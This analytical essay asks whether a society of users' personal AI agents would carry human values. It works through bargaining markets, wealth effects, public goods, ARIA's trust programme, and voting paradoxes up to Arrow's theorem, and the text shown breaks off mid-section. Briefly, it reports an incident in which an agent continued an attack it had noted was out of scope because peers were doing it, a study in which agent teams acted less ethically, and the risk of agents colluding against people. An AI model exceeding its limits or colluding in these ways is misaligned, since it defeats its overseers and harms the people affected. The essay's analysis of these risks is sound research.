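# Would a collective intelligence built from everyone's AI agents reflect human values, and would it be "us"?

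## The claim that a society of personal agents would carry human values

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, called its user (economists and lawyers say "principal"). It may answer mail, compare insurers, book a trip or negotiate with a landlord, within limits set by the user, the company providing the agent and the law. As more people acquire such agents, the agents will deal with one another more often, and some writers expect advanced AI as a whole to take the form of a society of many agents, each steered by its own user.

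An agent is aligned to its user if it acts as the user wants or would approve. The inheritance claim is that if every agent is aligned to its user, the collective, meaning all the agents together with the rules and institutions that join them, will have human values too. A bolder version says that the collective would be humanity in a new form. The claim is appealing because, if it were true, nobody would have to decide what a powerful AI should value. Each person would decide only for their own agent, and the collective's values would follow from those choices. But alignment to a user implies nothing about how an agent treats everyone else, and an agent aligned to a cruel user would help that user be cruel.

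### Whose agent it is

"Acting for" someone can describe quite different relationships. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) explains this through older intermediaries, such as lawyers, who represent one party to a deal, and matchmakers, who go between two. Either may serve the client or quietly serve themselves. Some intermediaries also determine what the parties can offer each other. The paper describes the big digital platforms as intermediaries that serve their own interests and shape the dealings they carry. It calls an AI agent that works the same way a platform agent. An agent advocate instead represents its user and has no competing obligation to a platform.

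The claim that a society of personal agents would inherit human values is about agents that act as advocates for the people they represent. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier describes such an agent as a "fiduciary extension of yourself". A fiduciary is someone legally required to put a client's interests first.

### Instructions, preferences and values

Suppose a user gives her agent the instruction "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon." She surely doesn't intend it to choose a fare that involves two nights on an airport floor. Her preferences, meaning how she ranks the options, may show in her past bookings, where she has always paid a little extra to fly direct. Her values are what she considers worth caring about on reflection. They may include flying less, which none of her bookings express.

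Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers several such targets and finds problems with each. Literal obedience can produce results nobody wanted, as when King Midas got what he asked for, or when an agent trained to maximise its score in a racing game circled forever without finishing the race. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Preferences inferred from behaviour are a poor target because people can want things that harm them, have wishes about how others should live, and learn to want little when they have had little. Asking what the user would want if she were rational and informed corrects her mistakes but not any malice. Her objective interests are also unsuitable, since stealing may be in her interest. Gabriel settles on values, by which he means moral principles, and argues that a fair process should choose them because people's moral beliefs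 differ so widely.

An agent that learns preferences from behaviour also needs some rule connecting what a person chooses with what she wants. The most common one in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

U is the person's utility, a number for how much she likes an outcome. E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from choosing c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she stops making mistakes. Flipping the sign of both β and U leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the bookings fit a woman who likes direct flights and tends to choose what she likes, but they fit equally well a woman who hates direct flights and tends to choose what she likes less. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,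 cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd readings. Whoever builds the agent therefore has to get assumptions about people from somewhere else.

Tan and colleagues make a deeper objection: people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a preference is at best a trace of a value. If someone holds two values that she cannot compare on a common scale, no single U represents her at all. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) places values and preferences in a hierarchy and notes that alignment research rarely addresses the difference explicitly. The difference matters a great deal for the inheritance claim, because a society of agents that perfectly tracked everyone's past choices would inherit those choices but might not inherit any values.

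### Who comes close to making the claim

The plainest statements of the claim come from people who reject it. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a "compositionality myth", the belief that systems made of aligned, fair and robust models "will inherit those properties". Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, write in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that one might expect teams of ethically trained agents to behave at least as ethically as single models, but they report that their teams behaved less ethically.

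This claim may be a straw man, because only its opponents state it. Bajaj and colleagues would reply that nobody needs to assert it, because testers and regulators who examine one model at a time already rely on it. That seems fair about testing, but the people who write hopefully about societies of agents make more careful claims, or different ones.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, is the most prominent statement of this claim. Evans and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion that is "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears (us!)", rather than the usual picture of a single machine improving itself until it far surpasses everyone. They argue partly from history. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions that held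 more knowledge than their staff did. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts, for example, did not understand what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues also point to current reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which produce something like a debate among different voices when they work on hard problems. In experiments that amplified this debate, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage in accuracy.

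Evans and colleagues look to institutions to align agents with human values. They compare the dominant training method, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better-rated ones, to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. Their alternative is institutional alignment. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they argue that societies of agents will need similar roles. In their view, governments will need AI systems that audit those of companies and of other branches of government, and companies will need systems that audit the government's. They come close to saying that the roles matter more than whether the agents filling them are good, which leaves open who defines the roles and for whose benefit.

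Petter Holme, a scientist who counts Evans among his role models, responded in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity, which may now balance those of collective intelligence. If so, neither people nor their agents will get much further. He also wants people to stop arguing from analogies with human society. AI is at present a model of humans, but optimisation for profit could soon make it so different that the analogy no longer holds. He also worries about vested interests (the essay's three authors all belong to a Google research team). Holme has no measurements either, and acknowledges that nobody knows which story is true. But his point about analogy weakens the inheritance claim in particular, because "societies of people carry human values, so societies of their agents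 will" is an argument from analogy.

The patchwork AGI hypothesis is a more technical version of the same expectation. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind and including Krier, suggest that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent has a second search for news and filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the analysis, then writes the report. They argue that the economics favour such networks because a top model costs too much for most tasks and cheaper specialists are good enough. Such a system might have no clear moment of arrival, and people might not recognise it when it came. Tomašev and colleagues don't rely on the agents' alignment alone either.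 They require it as part of a four-layer scheme that also includes market rules, monitoring and legal liability.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, thinks it is a mistake to wait for superintelligence because it has existed for thousands of years. Corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that no person can, he told a Harvard audience in November 2025, in a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* accepts this only in a limited sense, noting that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any present human group. Weyl does not assume that a collective is good because it is made up of people. His examples include societies whose members are individually well informed but increasingly unable to act together,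 because they misjudge what their opponents believe. AI trained in such fractured surroundings inherits their instability, he warns in a lecture described in the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*.

In VentureBeat, Louis Rosenberg describes the prospect of a superintelligence "inherently aligned with human values, morals and sensibilities". Unanimous AI, the company he founded, develops a system that divides a large crowd into chat groups of about five people. An AI agent in each group listens and passes the gist to a neighbouring group as if it were a member there, so arguments spread through the whole crowd. Rosenberg cites a test from *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (2023), which he wrote with Willcox and Schumann, who were also at the company. They showed about 240 people a photograph of a jar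 holding 659 gumballs. The average person's guess was off by 361, the mean of everyone's separate guesses by 163, and the connected crowd's answer, after four minutes of chat, by 82.

This is a respectable result about estimation, but the number of gumballs in a jar has a right answer, and estimating it didn't involve anyone's values. More important for the inheritance claim, the members of Rosenberg's swarm are people who take part in the conversation themselves, and the AI only relays what they say. If human values are inherent in such a system, that is because humans are in it, so the argument loses its premise when delegates replace them.

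### Three senses of "us"

These writers call the collective "us", or nearly so, because of different relations between people and the collective. It may be made from us. Evans and colleagues call every parameter of a language model (every number that training adjusts) a residue of human communication. It may act for us. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives". Or we may be members of it, as in Weyl's "we are the superintelligence". The Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* likewise records the hope that people will become one self-aware whole together with their machines and environment.

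None of these relations implies the others. A model trained on human writing can work for an advertiser. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network that hires people for narrow jobs or physical work, while the agents alone set the objectives. People would be members of that collective in a sense, but it would not act for them.

### What would have to be true

For the inheritance claim to hold, five conditions have to hold together:

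1. Each agent represents its user faithfully.
2. Everyone whom the collective affects has an agent of comparable ability.
3. Interaction leaves the agents' aims intact.
4. The way of combining results is coherent and answers to what people put in.
5. One can attribute the result to the people behind the agents.

The first four bear on whether the collective's conduct answers to what people value, the last on whether its acts are ours.

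Kapoor and colleagues think the market will not supply faithful agents by default. The platform companies have the users and the data, and billions in AI investment to earn back. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) describes small biases that add up over a long task even though each step seems to help the user. Krier expects users to leave disloyal agents once switching is nearly effortless. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to get harder, because an agent that has learned about its user for years will serve her far better than a new one could. How hard switching becomes depends largely on whether users can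 take what their agents know about them to a competitor.

Governments could give poor people a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders, and Krier proposes something similar. But this would not help those who cannot instruct an agent, such as people not yet born and other sentient animals, whose interests Gabriel says might count. In a society of personal agents, their interests would be represented only to the extent that the agents' users care about them.

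The evidence on how agents interact is newer. Bajaj and colleagues had four agents judge 5,760 invented credit applications in turn, as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. They ran the agents in all 24 possible orders, keeping the agents and their instructions the same. Even with models of about 70 billion parameters, the approval rate varied by at least 14 percentage points depending on the order, and was lowest when the risk manager went first. With these large models, later agents agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9% of the time. That agreement alone is weak evidence that the agents influenced each other, since all four ran on one base model and might have agreed anyway. The effect of the order is stronger evidence. The agents played roles in a bank and did not represent actual people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about personal agents.

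*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more generally that aligned systems can form harmful collectives. It also quotes an agent from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, which was investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR classed the episode as misalignment, so it is not a clear example of aligned agents causing harm together, but the agent did cite its peers as a reason to exceed a limit it had just identified.

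Bajaj and colleagues could remove the effect of order by letting the four agents decide separately and giving a fifth the final word. With the smallest model as judge, the committee then approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from applicants with poor credit. Groups of applicants came out nearly equal, so the usual fairness measures looked good. The result was perfectly consistent and answered to almost nothing in the applications, which is why the fourth condition asks for both. (A larger model in the same seat did better.)

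An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences or judgments into one collective result, and any such rule has to meet both of those demands. Tan and colleagues doubt that summed preferences track what is good for people or acceptable to them, and note that people may gain by misreporting what they want. Großmann cites Eckersley, who used impossibility theorems about voting to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Großmann concedes that those who, like Gabriel, look for a fair process rather than the right values have a more plausible plan, but they then have to define fairness.

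Even where everything else works, so many agents may contribute to an outcome that nobody can trace who is responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues mention this "problem of many hands" and add that a group may come to have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. As a remedy, they propose tying each agent's cryptographic identity to a legal owner before it may trade. This would give an injured party someone to sue, but it would not settle whether an outcome that no user chose or would have approved is something the users did.

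## A market in which everyone's agent bargains

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, describes in detail how a society of personal agents might settle conflicts between their users. He focuses on externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on someone who had no part in the deal that caused them. For example, a shop and its customer agree on a delivery, and a child who lives along the route breathes the diesel fumes. Governments usually respond with rules and taxes. Krier finds these clumsy because officials cannot know what the people on the spot know, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

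His alternative comes from another economist, Ronald Coase, who argued that people would settle such conflicts themselves if bargaining were cheap. Suppose a factory gains 100 by polluting and its only neighbour loses 60. If she has a right to clean air, the factory can offer her 80 for permission, and both gain. If the factory has a right to pollute, she could offer it at most 60 to stop, which it would refuse. The factory pollutes either way, and the right determines only whether she gets paid. According to the Coase theorem, when bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which right, the parties reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that no further deal could improve for all of them. In the simplest version, they reach the same outcome whoever starts with the right.

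Real bargaining is expensive. Someone has to find everyone affected, agree on terms with them and make sure they keep to the deal. Economists call these expenses transaction costs, and with thousands of neighbours they usually exceed anything people could gain from a deal. Coase knew this and offered his theorem as a benchmark rather than a description. Krier proposes that agents could bring these costs close to zero, so a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies in computing.

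### How the agents would strike a deal

The agent first learns its user's preferences through conversations and adjustable settings, and it keeps learning over time. It might know that she tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her commute. Krier expects this model of her to improve but never to be perfect.

Next, the agent turns her preferences into prices and announces them to other agents. In Krier's main example, the user has a child with asthma, so her agent asks a high price for diesel trucks to enter her street. A delivery truck's agent sees the price while planning its route and compares the fee, which would go to her and her neighbours, with the cost of driving another way. Essential deliveries can still get through because trucks aren't banned, but the delivery company now has to pay to pollute her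 street.

Krier expects that if a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents will immediately drop their prices, or even pay her to come through, because people want her to get there. This prediction depends on users caring about her. If they were indifferent, their agents would keep charging her and would still be representing them faithfully.

A single household has little leverage over a large polluter. Krier therefore imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition as soon as a factory proposes to raise its emissions, and naming one price on behalf of all the residents. Automated escrow would hold the factory's money until each side had done what it agreed to do, and reputation systems would discourage cheating.

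Coalitions are also vulnerable to holdouts. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them can demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a voluntary "bargaining club". Each member privately enters the least she would accept, software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every member is paid the same price. He says members then do best to enter their true minimum, because overstating it may make the developer refuse and does not raise the member's own payment. That seems right for most members, but not for the one with the highest entry. A common price that satisfies everyone has to be at least as high as that entry, so that member sets the price and can gain by asking for more.

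Krier proposes two further safeguards. One resembles a Harberger tax, which makes people pay tax on the value they claim. If someone says her house is worth $10 million to her so that she can block a building, she owes tax on $10 million. The other is for people who lose when nothing gets built, such as tenants facing higher rents. Their agents would add up their losses, and a coalition that vetoed the project would have to reimburse the people who lost.

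Agents can also make deals where no harm is at stake. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who want the same holiday accommodation on the same dates. One agent gives way in return for money from the other, which it can then spend on something its user cares about more.

### When the starting right decides

The neighbour in the first example put a single number, 60, on clean air. Most people would give two numbers, the amount they would pay to get it and the higher amount they would accept to give it up.

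Suppose she is poor. She would pay at most 60 for clean air because she needs the rest of her money for other things, but she would want at least 150 to give it up. The factory still gains 100 by polluting. If she holds the right, the factory would have to offer her at least 150, more than it gains by polluting, so the air stays clean. If the factory holds the right, it wants at least 100 to stop and she can offer only 60, so it pollutes. The outcome depends on who holds the right, even though her values are the same in both cases, bargaining is free, and both outcomes are efficient.

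These numbers follow from an ordinary model of a person for whom each extra unit of money matters less the more she has:

U = ln(w) + a

Here U is her utility, w is her money, ln is the natural logarithm, and a is the value she places on clean air, which she gets only if the air is clean. Let a be ln 2.5, so that clean air is worth as much to her as having two and a half times her money. With 100 to start with, paying 60 leaves her 40, and 40 with clean air is exactly as good as 100 without it. Accepting 150 leaves her 250, and 250 with dirty air is exactly as good as 100 with clean air. Now keep a fixed and change only how much money she has:

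| Her money | Most she would pay | Least she would accept | If she holds the right | If the factory holds the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 75 | Polluted | Polluted |
| 100 | 60 | 150 | Clean | Polluted |
| 200 | 120 | 300 | Clean | Clean |

The three residents in the table value clean air equally. The poorest sells the right to it if she has it, the richest buys the right if someone else has it, and for the one in between, the outcome depends on who had the right at the start. This is a serious problem for the inheritance claim, because these outcomes could occur even if every agent were perfectly aligned to its user. The market responds to what people value, but it weights their values by their money and existing rights.

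Krier concedes most of this. He writes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. He also mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. This can make the two numbers differ even for people with plenty of money. Agents could correct for the effect, but he leaves open whether they should. To do so, an agent would have to decide which of its user's two numbers was the real one.

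### Krier's remedies

Krier calls the initial rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality" because they matter so much. He would start from the rights courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, he suggested keeping an existing 11 pm noise curfew but using it to switch who pays. Anyone who wants quiet before 11 would pay the noisy neighbour to stop, and after 11 the noisy neighbour would pay.

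One of the hosts then asked whether a colleague who never showers has a right to smell, or whether the others have a right not to smell him. Krier admitted this was "highly political" and said he was biased towards freedom, since the smell did no harm. The hosts protested that it did. The exchange was a joke, but people have to settle what counts as harm before any bargaining can begin, and agents that know their users' prices can't settle it for them.

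Krier's second remedy is to take some matters out of the market and decide them by equal votes, regardless of wealth. Agents would use prices for delivery routes and votes for "community values like neighborhood character". Yet a few paragraphs later, when a developer wants to put up an ugly building, he leaves the decision to price, saying that residents who truly value their neighbourhood's character will ask a high one. By the reasoning in the table, rich residents will ask a high price but poor ones may not. Krier also doesn't say who would decide which matters are settled by price and which by vote.

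Krier proposes subsidised agents for poor people, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, with generous credits for democratic decisions, healthcare and education and none for disputes over garage parking. These agents would help poor people bargain, and Tomašev and colleagues note that preliminary studies suggest more capable agents get their users better deals. But even a skilled agent can't buy clean air for 60 from a factory whose minimum price is 100. The poor resident would need to have about 167 before she was willing to pay that much. Krier also mentions giving everyone a base allocation of "agent wealth" to spend as they choose. This might help her more, provided that she could use it to pay the factory and not only for computing.

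Tomašev and colleagues consider creating special currencies for agents, partly to protect the ordinary economy from instability in agent markets. If every user received the same amount, bids would depend less on wealth. But wealth would matter more again as soon as people could freely exchange the currency for ordinary money.

Unequal means also change how the tax on inflated claims affects people. The poor resident who says she would need 150 is telling the truth, but the tax would charge her as much as it would charge someone bluffing at 150, and she has less to pay it with.

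Krier would not put a price on everything. Nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, so the state has to forbid such acts, as well as define property and enforce contracts. He acknowledges a difficulty that the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. No outside authority can hold a government to its promises, so those in power can always break a deal later. Krier hopes that public prices and automated auditing would give them more to lose by doing so. But deciding what can have a price is itself a moral judgement. Krier would allow a price for diesel fumes but not for weapons of mass destruction, while a parent who thinks that nobody should be able to pay for the right to harm her child's lungs would not allow one for the fumes either.

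### Law, provider, user

Krier wants an agent to answer to the law, the company that provides it, and its user, in that order. Because the law comes first, an agent may not help its user commit fraud or hire a hitman. The provider may then set its own terms and refuse topics that it thinks would damage its brand. Within those limits, the agent is the user's advocate, and she can tune it to her own values.

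A collective of such agents would therefore carry values from all three layers. This is often desirable, since the law limits what a cruel user's agent can do, but an unjust law would also bind every agent. Krier relies on competition to limit the provider's influence. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are less sure that competition will be enough. If successful agent companies need their own base models, they expect the agent industry to become about as concentrated as the model industry. With only a few providers, one company's decision about what its agents won't discuss would affect a large share of all negotiations.

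### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit themselves, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Few people care enough to pay for these alone, but everyone might gain if they all paid together.

Forethought, a research group, illustrates this with 10 billion people who share $100 trillion equally, so that each has $10,000. Each person's utility is

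u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what she spends on her own basic needs, y is what she spends on projects that only she values, and g is everyone's total spending on a good that all of them value slightly. Acting alone, she spends $400 on basics, the point at which another dollar there would bring her only 0.025, the same as a dollar on her private projects. She puts the other $9,600 into those projects and nothing into the shared good.

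Now suppose everyone can agree to match one another's spending. Each dollar she gives then brings $10 billion to the shared good, which gives her 0.05 units of utility, twice as much as spending the dollar on her own projects. Everyone spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good, and each person's utility rises from 260 to 505. People who care only very slightly about a moral goal can therefore be better off, by their own standards, if they all agree to spend almost everything on it.

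Krier hopes that bargaining agents might one day fund national public goods. Forethought was also optimistic about voluntary deals at first, but came to doubt them because each person would rather free-ride on what others pay. For example, three neighbours of the factory might each be willing to pay up to 60 for clean air, while the factory wants 100 to stop polluting. Any two of them could pay 50 each, and the third would get clean air for nothing. A contract that needs all three signatures collapses if one person refuses, perhaps by mistake, while a contract that needs only two gives each neighbour a reason to wait for the others to sign. Faster communication between their agents would not solve this, because the obstacle is the incentive to let others pay.

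The problem gets worse in larger groups. If a contract takes effect once 90% of people sign, signing is worthwhile only for someone who thinks her own signature has a decent chance of being decisive. In Forethought's models, such contracts usually fail for populations from thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some classes of one-shot schemes, no voluntary mechanism can guarantee that everyone contributes. It raises the further concern that people in a technologically advanced future might alter themselves to stop caring about a good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. People with personal agents would hardly need to do this, because they could tell their agents to say that they didn't care.

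Forethought concludes that power should be spread widely, so that many people share in the gains, but that "highly fragmented governance" would lose those gains. It favours governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Krier also keeps a state, so they disagree about how much to leave to bargaining once the state enforces contracts and forbids catastrophic harm. I think Forethought has the better argument on shared moral goods, at least until someone produces a voluntary scheme that works. But its conclusion depends on people's preferences. If people set aside a fixed share of their money for moral causes regardless of what it achieves, which Forethought says fits how they behave today, coordination changes nothing. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

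### What cheap bargaining does to a market

Shahidi and four other economists accept that agents will reduce transaction costs and ask what else would change, starting with what an agent can know. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to an agent. Someone buying one may care about the commute, the schools, the light, the age of the building and dozens of other things. The buyer may be unable to state all these preferences, or the agent may misunderstand them, and small errors add up. The economists therefore expect the number of preferences involved to be a key predictor of whether people use agents for a given kind of choice. Even so, they think agents will probably catch on first in markets such as real estate and job search, where the stakes are high and many people already hire human agents.

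In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild replies that people often don't know what they want until someone helps them work it out, and that agents should be compared with real people rather than with an all-knowing ideal. That is a fair standard for a shopping assistant. But an agent that helps its user discover her preferences may also be shaping them, which is more worrying for the inheritance claim.

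Much then depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call a platform's own agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, because the user borrows it for the occasion. It works more smoothly on the platform than an agent she brings along, but it serves the platform's interests as well as hers. Rothschild expects users to end up with their own agents, provided that platforms don't stop outside agents from communicating with the platforms' own.

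Making transactions easier can also cause problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive a flood of applications and find it harder to pick the right person. They also lose information, since a carefully written letter used to suggest that the applicant really wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to reintroduce some transaction costs deliberately, for example by charging for each post. A market without any transaction costs would lose some of its evidence about what people care about.

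Krier's instant coalitions are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person runs thousands of agents under invented names. An apparent coalition of 10,000 residents might therefore contain far fewer people. Proof of personhood, such as an iris scan, could prevent this, but only if nearly everyone adopted it.

An agent that reveals its user's preferences accurately helps sellers offer her the right product, but also helps them charge her the most she is willing to pay. Agents may therefore withhold information, and sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare. In the asthma example, the high price the mother asks protects her only while she has the right to clean air. If the truck drivers had the right to pollute instead, announcing how much she would pay to keep them away would give them a reason to threaten to come.

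Speed adds a different risk. Tomašev and colleagues compare negotiating agents with the trading algorithms widely thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed faster than people could react. They propose deciding in advance how "permeable" the agents' economy should be, meaning how much it and the ordinary economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default because no single actor controls the boundary between the two.

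The chapter is most hopeful about markets that economists have long known how to design but could rarely run. In deferred acceptance, a method that Gale and Shapley published in 1962, each job applicant first applies to her favourite employer. Every employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This repeats until every applicant either has a place or has nowhere left to apply. The method never leaves an applicant and an employer apart when both would rather be matched with each other, and applicants gain nothing by lying about their rankings. It requires each side to rank many options, which people find exhausting but agents might do easily. It also involves no bidding, so an applicant with little money is not outbid by one with more. The chapter's most important lesson for the inheritance claim may be that the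 same faithful agents, with the same users, can produce quite different results under different rules.

### An attempt to build the parts

The British research agency ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on some of the technology such a market would need. The first version of its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust*, by Obadia and Nicola Greco, cites Krier as well as Shahidi and colleagues. It lists three things agents need to represent people faithfully: alignment with their users' preferences, enough intelligence for the task, and the ability to coordinate with others who have competing aims and private information. ARIA is working on the third and believes it can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

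Its tools are mainly cryptography and secure hardware. For example, two agents might negotiate by sharing private data inside hardware guaranteed to erase it if the deal falls through. That could ease the mother's problem with announcing her price, since her agent could find out whether a deal was possible without leaving the other side a record of what she would have paid. The thesis sets out three tracks: shared tools, fundamental research, and an Arena where teams compete. According to ARIA, the Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while hostile teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses. It is due to open in early 2027.

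ARIA leaves much of Krier's scheme to others. Its thesis excludes regulation and how to align agents with several layers of society when their aims conflict. ARIA has also told applicants that this is not an AI safety programme and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. This division of labour is reasonable for a research programme, and the thesis lists risks such as greater inequality and agents that use cryptography to collude against people. But the programme's main measure of success is whether agents can coordinate at least as well as humans among parties who do not trust one another. Agents could pass that test while securely enforcing a deal in which the factory keeps its right to pollute and the poor resident keeps her 60.

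## An assembly of agents that vote as their users would

A market gives more weight to users who have more money, which is partly why Krier would decide some matters by equal votes instead. Suppose a town decides all its public questions that way. Every resident has a personal agent that knows her ranking of the options perfectly and votes accordingly, and all votes count equally. The agents are loyal, everyone has one, and voting doesn't change the agents' aims, so the first three conditions for the inheritance claim hold by assumption. The fourth condition requires a way of combining the votes that is coherent and responds to what people put in. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of this problem.

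### A majority against every option

The town has one empty plot and three residents, who rank its possible uses as follows:

| User | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Park | Housing | Road |
| Owen | Housing | Road | Park |
| Ines | Road | Park | Housing |

Joan and Ines prefer the park to housing, Joan and Owen prefer housing to the road, and Owen and Ines prefer the road to the park. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a circle even though each user's ranking is consistent. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

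The town could vote on two options first and then put the winner up against the third. If park and housing go first, the park wins and then loses to the road. If housing and road go first, housing wins and then loses to the park. If road and park go first, the road wins and then loses to housing. The last option to enter always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the winner. In an assembly of agents, that might be the company whose software runs the votes, and it could get the result it wanted even if every agent represented its user faithfully.

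Cycles are not very common with so few voters and options. If each of the three users were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Real rankings aren't random, and people who broadly agree rarely produce cycles. But with random rankings, cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and agents could rank hundreds of options without tiring as people would.

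### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule would avoid the problem. In work he began as a graduate student, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered all possible rules at once by asking which of them meet certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
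- **The Pareto condition.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranks it higher too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether the collective ranks the park above housing depends only on how each person ranks those two. What people think of the road makes no difference.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

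Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second.

One proof of this uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. The Pareto condition makes the whole town decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

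Suppose we split a decisive group into two parts. Everyone in one part has Joan's ranking, everyone in the other has Owen's, and everyone outside the group has Ines's. Both parts prefer housing to the road, so the collective does too. If the collective ranks the park above the road, Joan's part has prevailed, because only that part prefers the park to the road. If the collective instead ranks the road level with the park or above it, it must rank housing above the park, because it ranks housing above the road. Only Owen's part prefers housing to the park, so Owen's part has prevailed. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options.

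That power spreads to other pairs. Suppose Joan's part prevailed on park over road, and its members rank the park first, the road second and housing last, while everyone else ranks the road first and the other two in any order. The collective puts the park above the road because Joan's part prevails there, and the road above housing because everybody does. It must therefore put the park above housing, whatever the others think about those two. By independence, it must do so whenever Joan's part prefers the park to housing. Repeating the argument covers every pair, so Joan's part is decisive. Splitting it repeatedly leaves one person, who is a dictator. Dourado's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* outlines Arrow's original proof, which assumes two people and three options and derives a contradiction.

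The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. If he was right, there is no will of the people for a society of agents to represent. But Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments", so it may be reasonable to give one of them up.

### Ways out and what they cost

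Most of the combinations of preferences that Arrow's first condition covers may never arise in a town. Suppose the town is deciding whether to spend a little, a moderate amount or a lot on the park, and each user has a favourite amount and likes the others less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number, ties can make the ranking inconsistent. One fix is to add a "phantom" voter, but someone has to decide in advance how the phantom votes.

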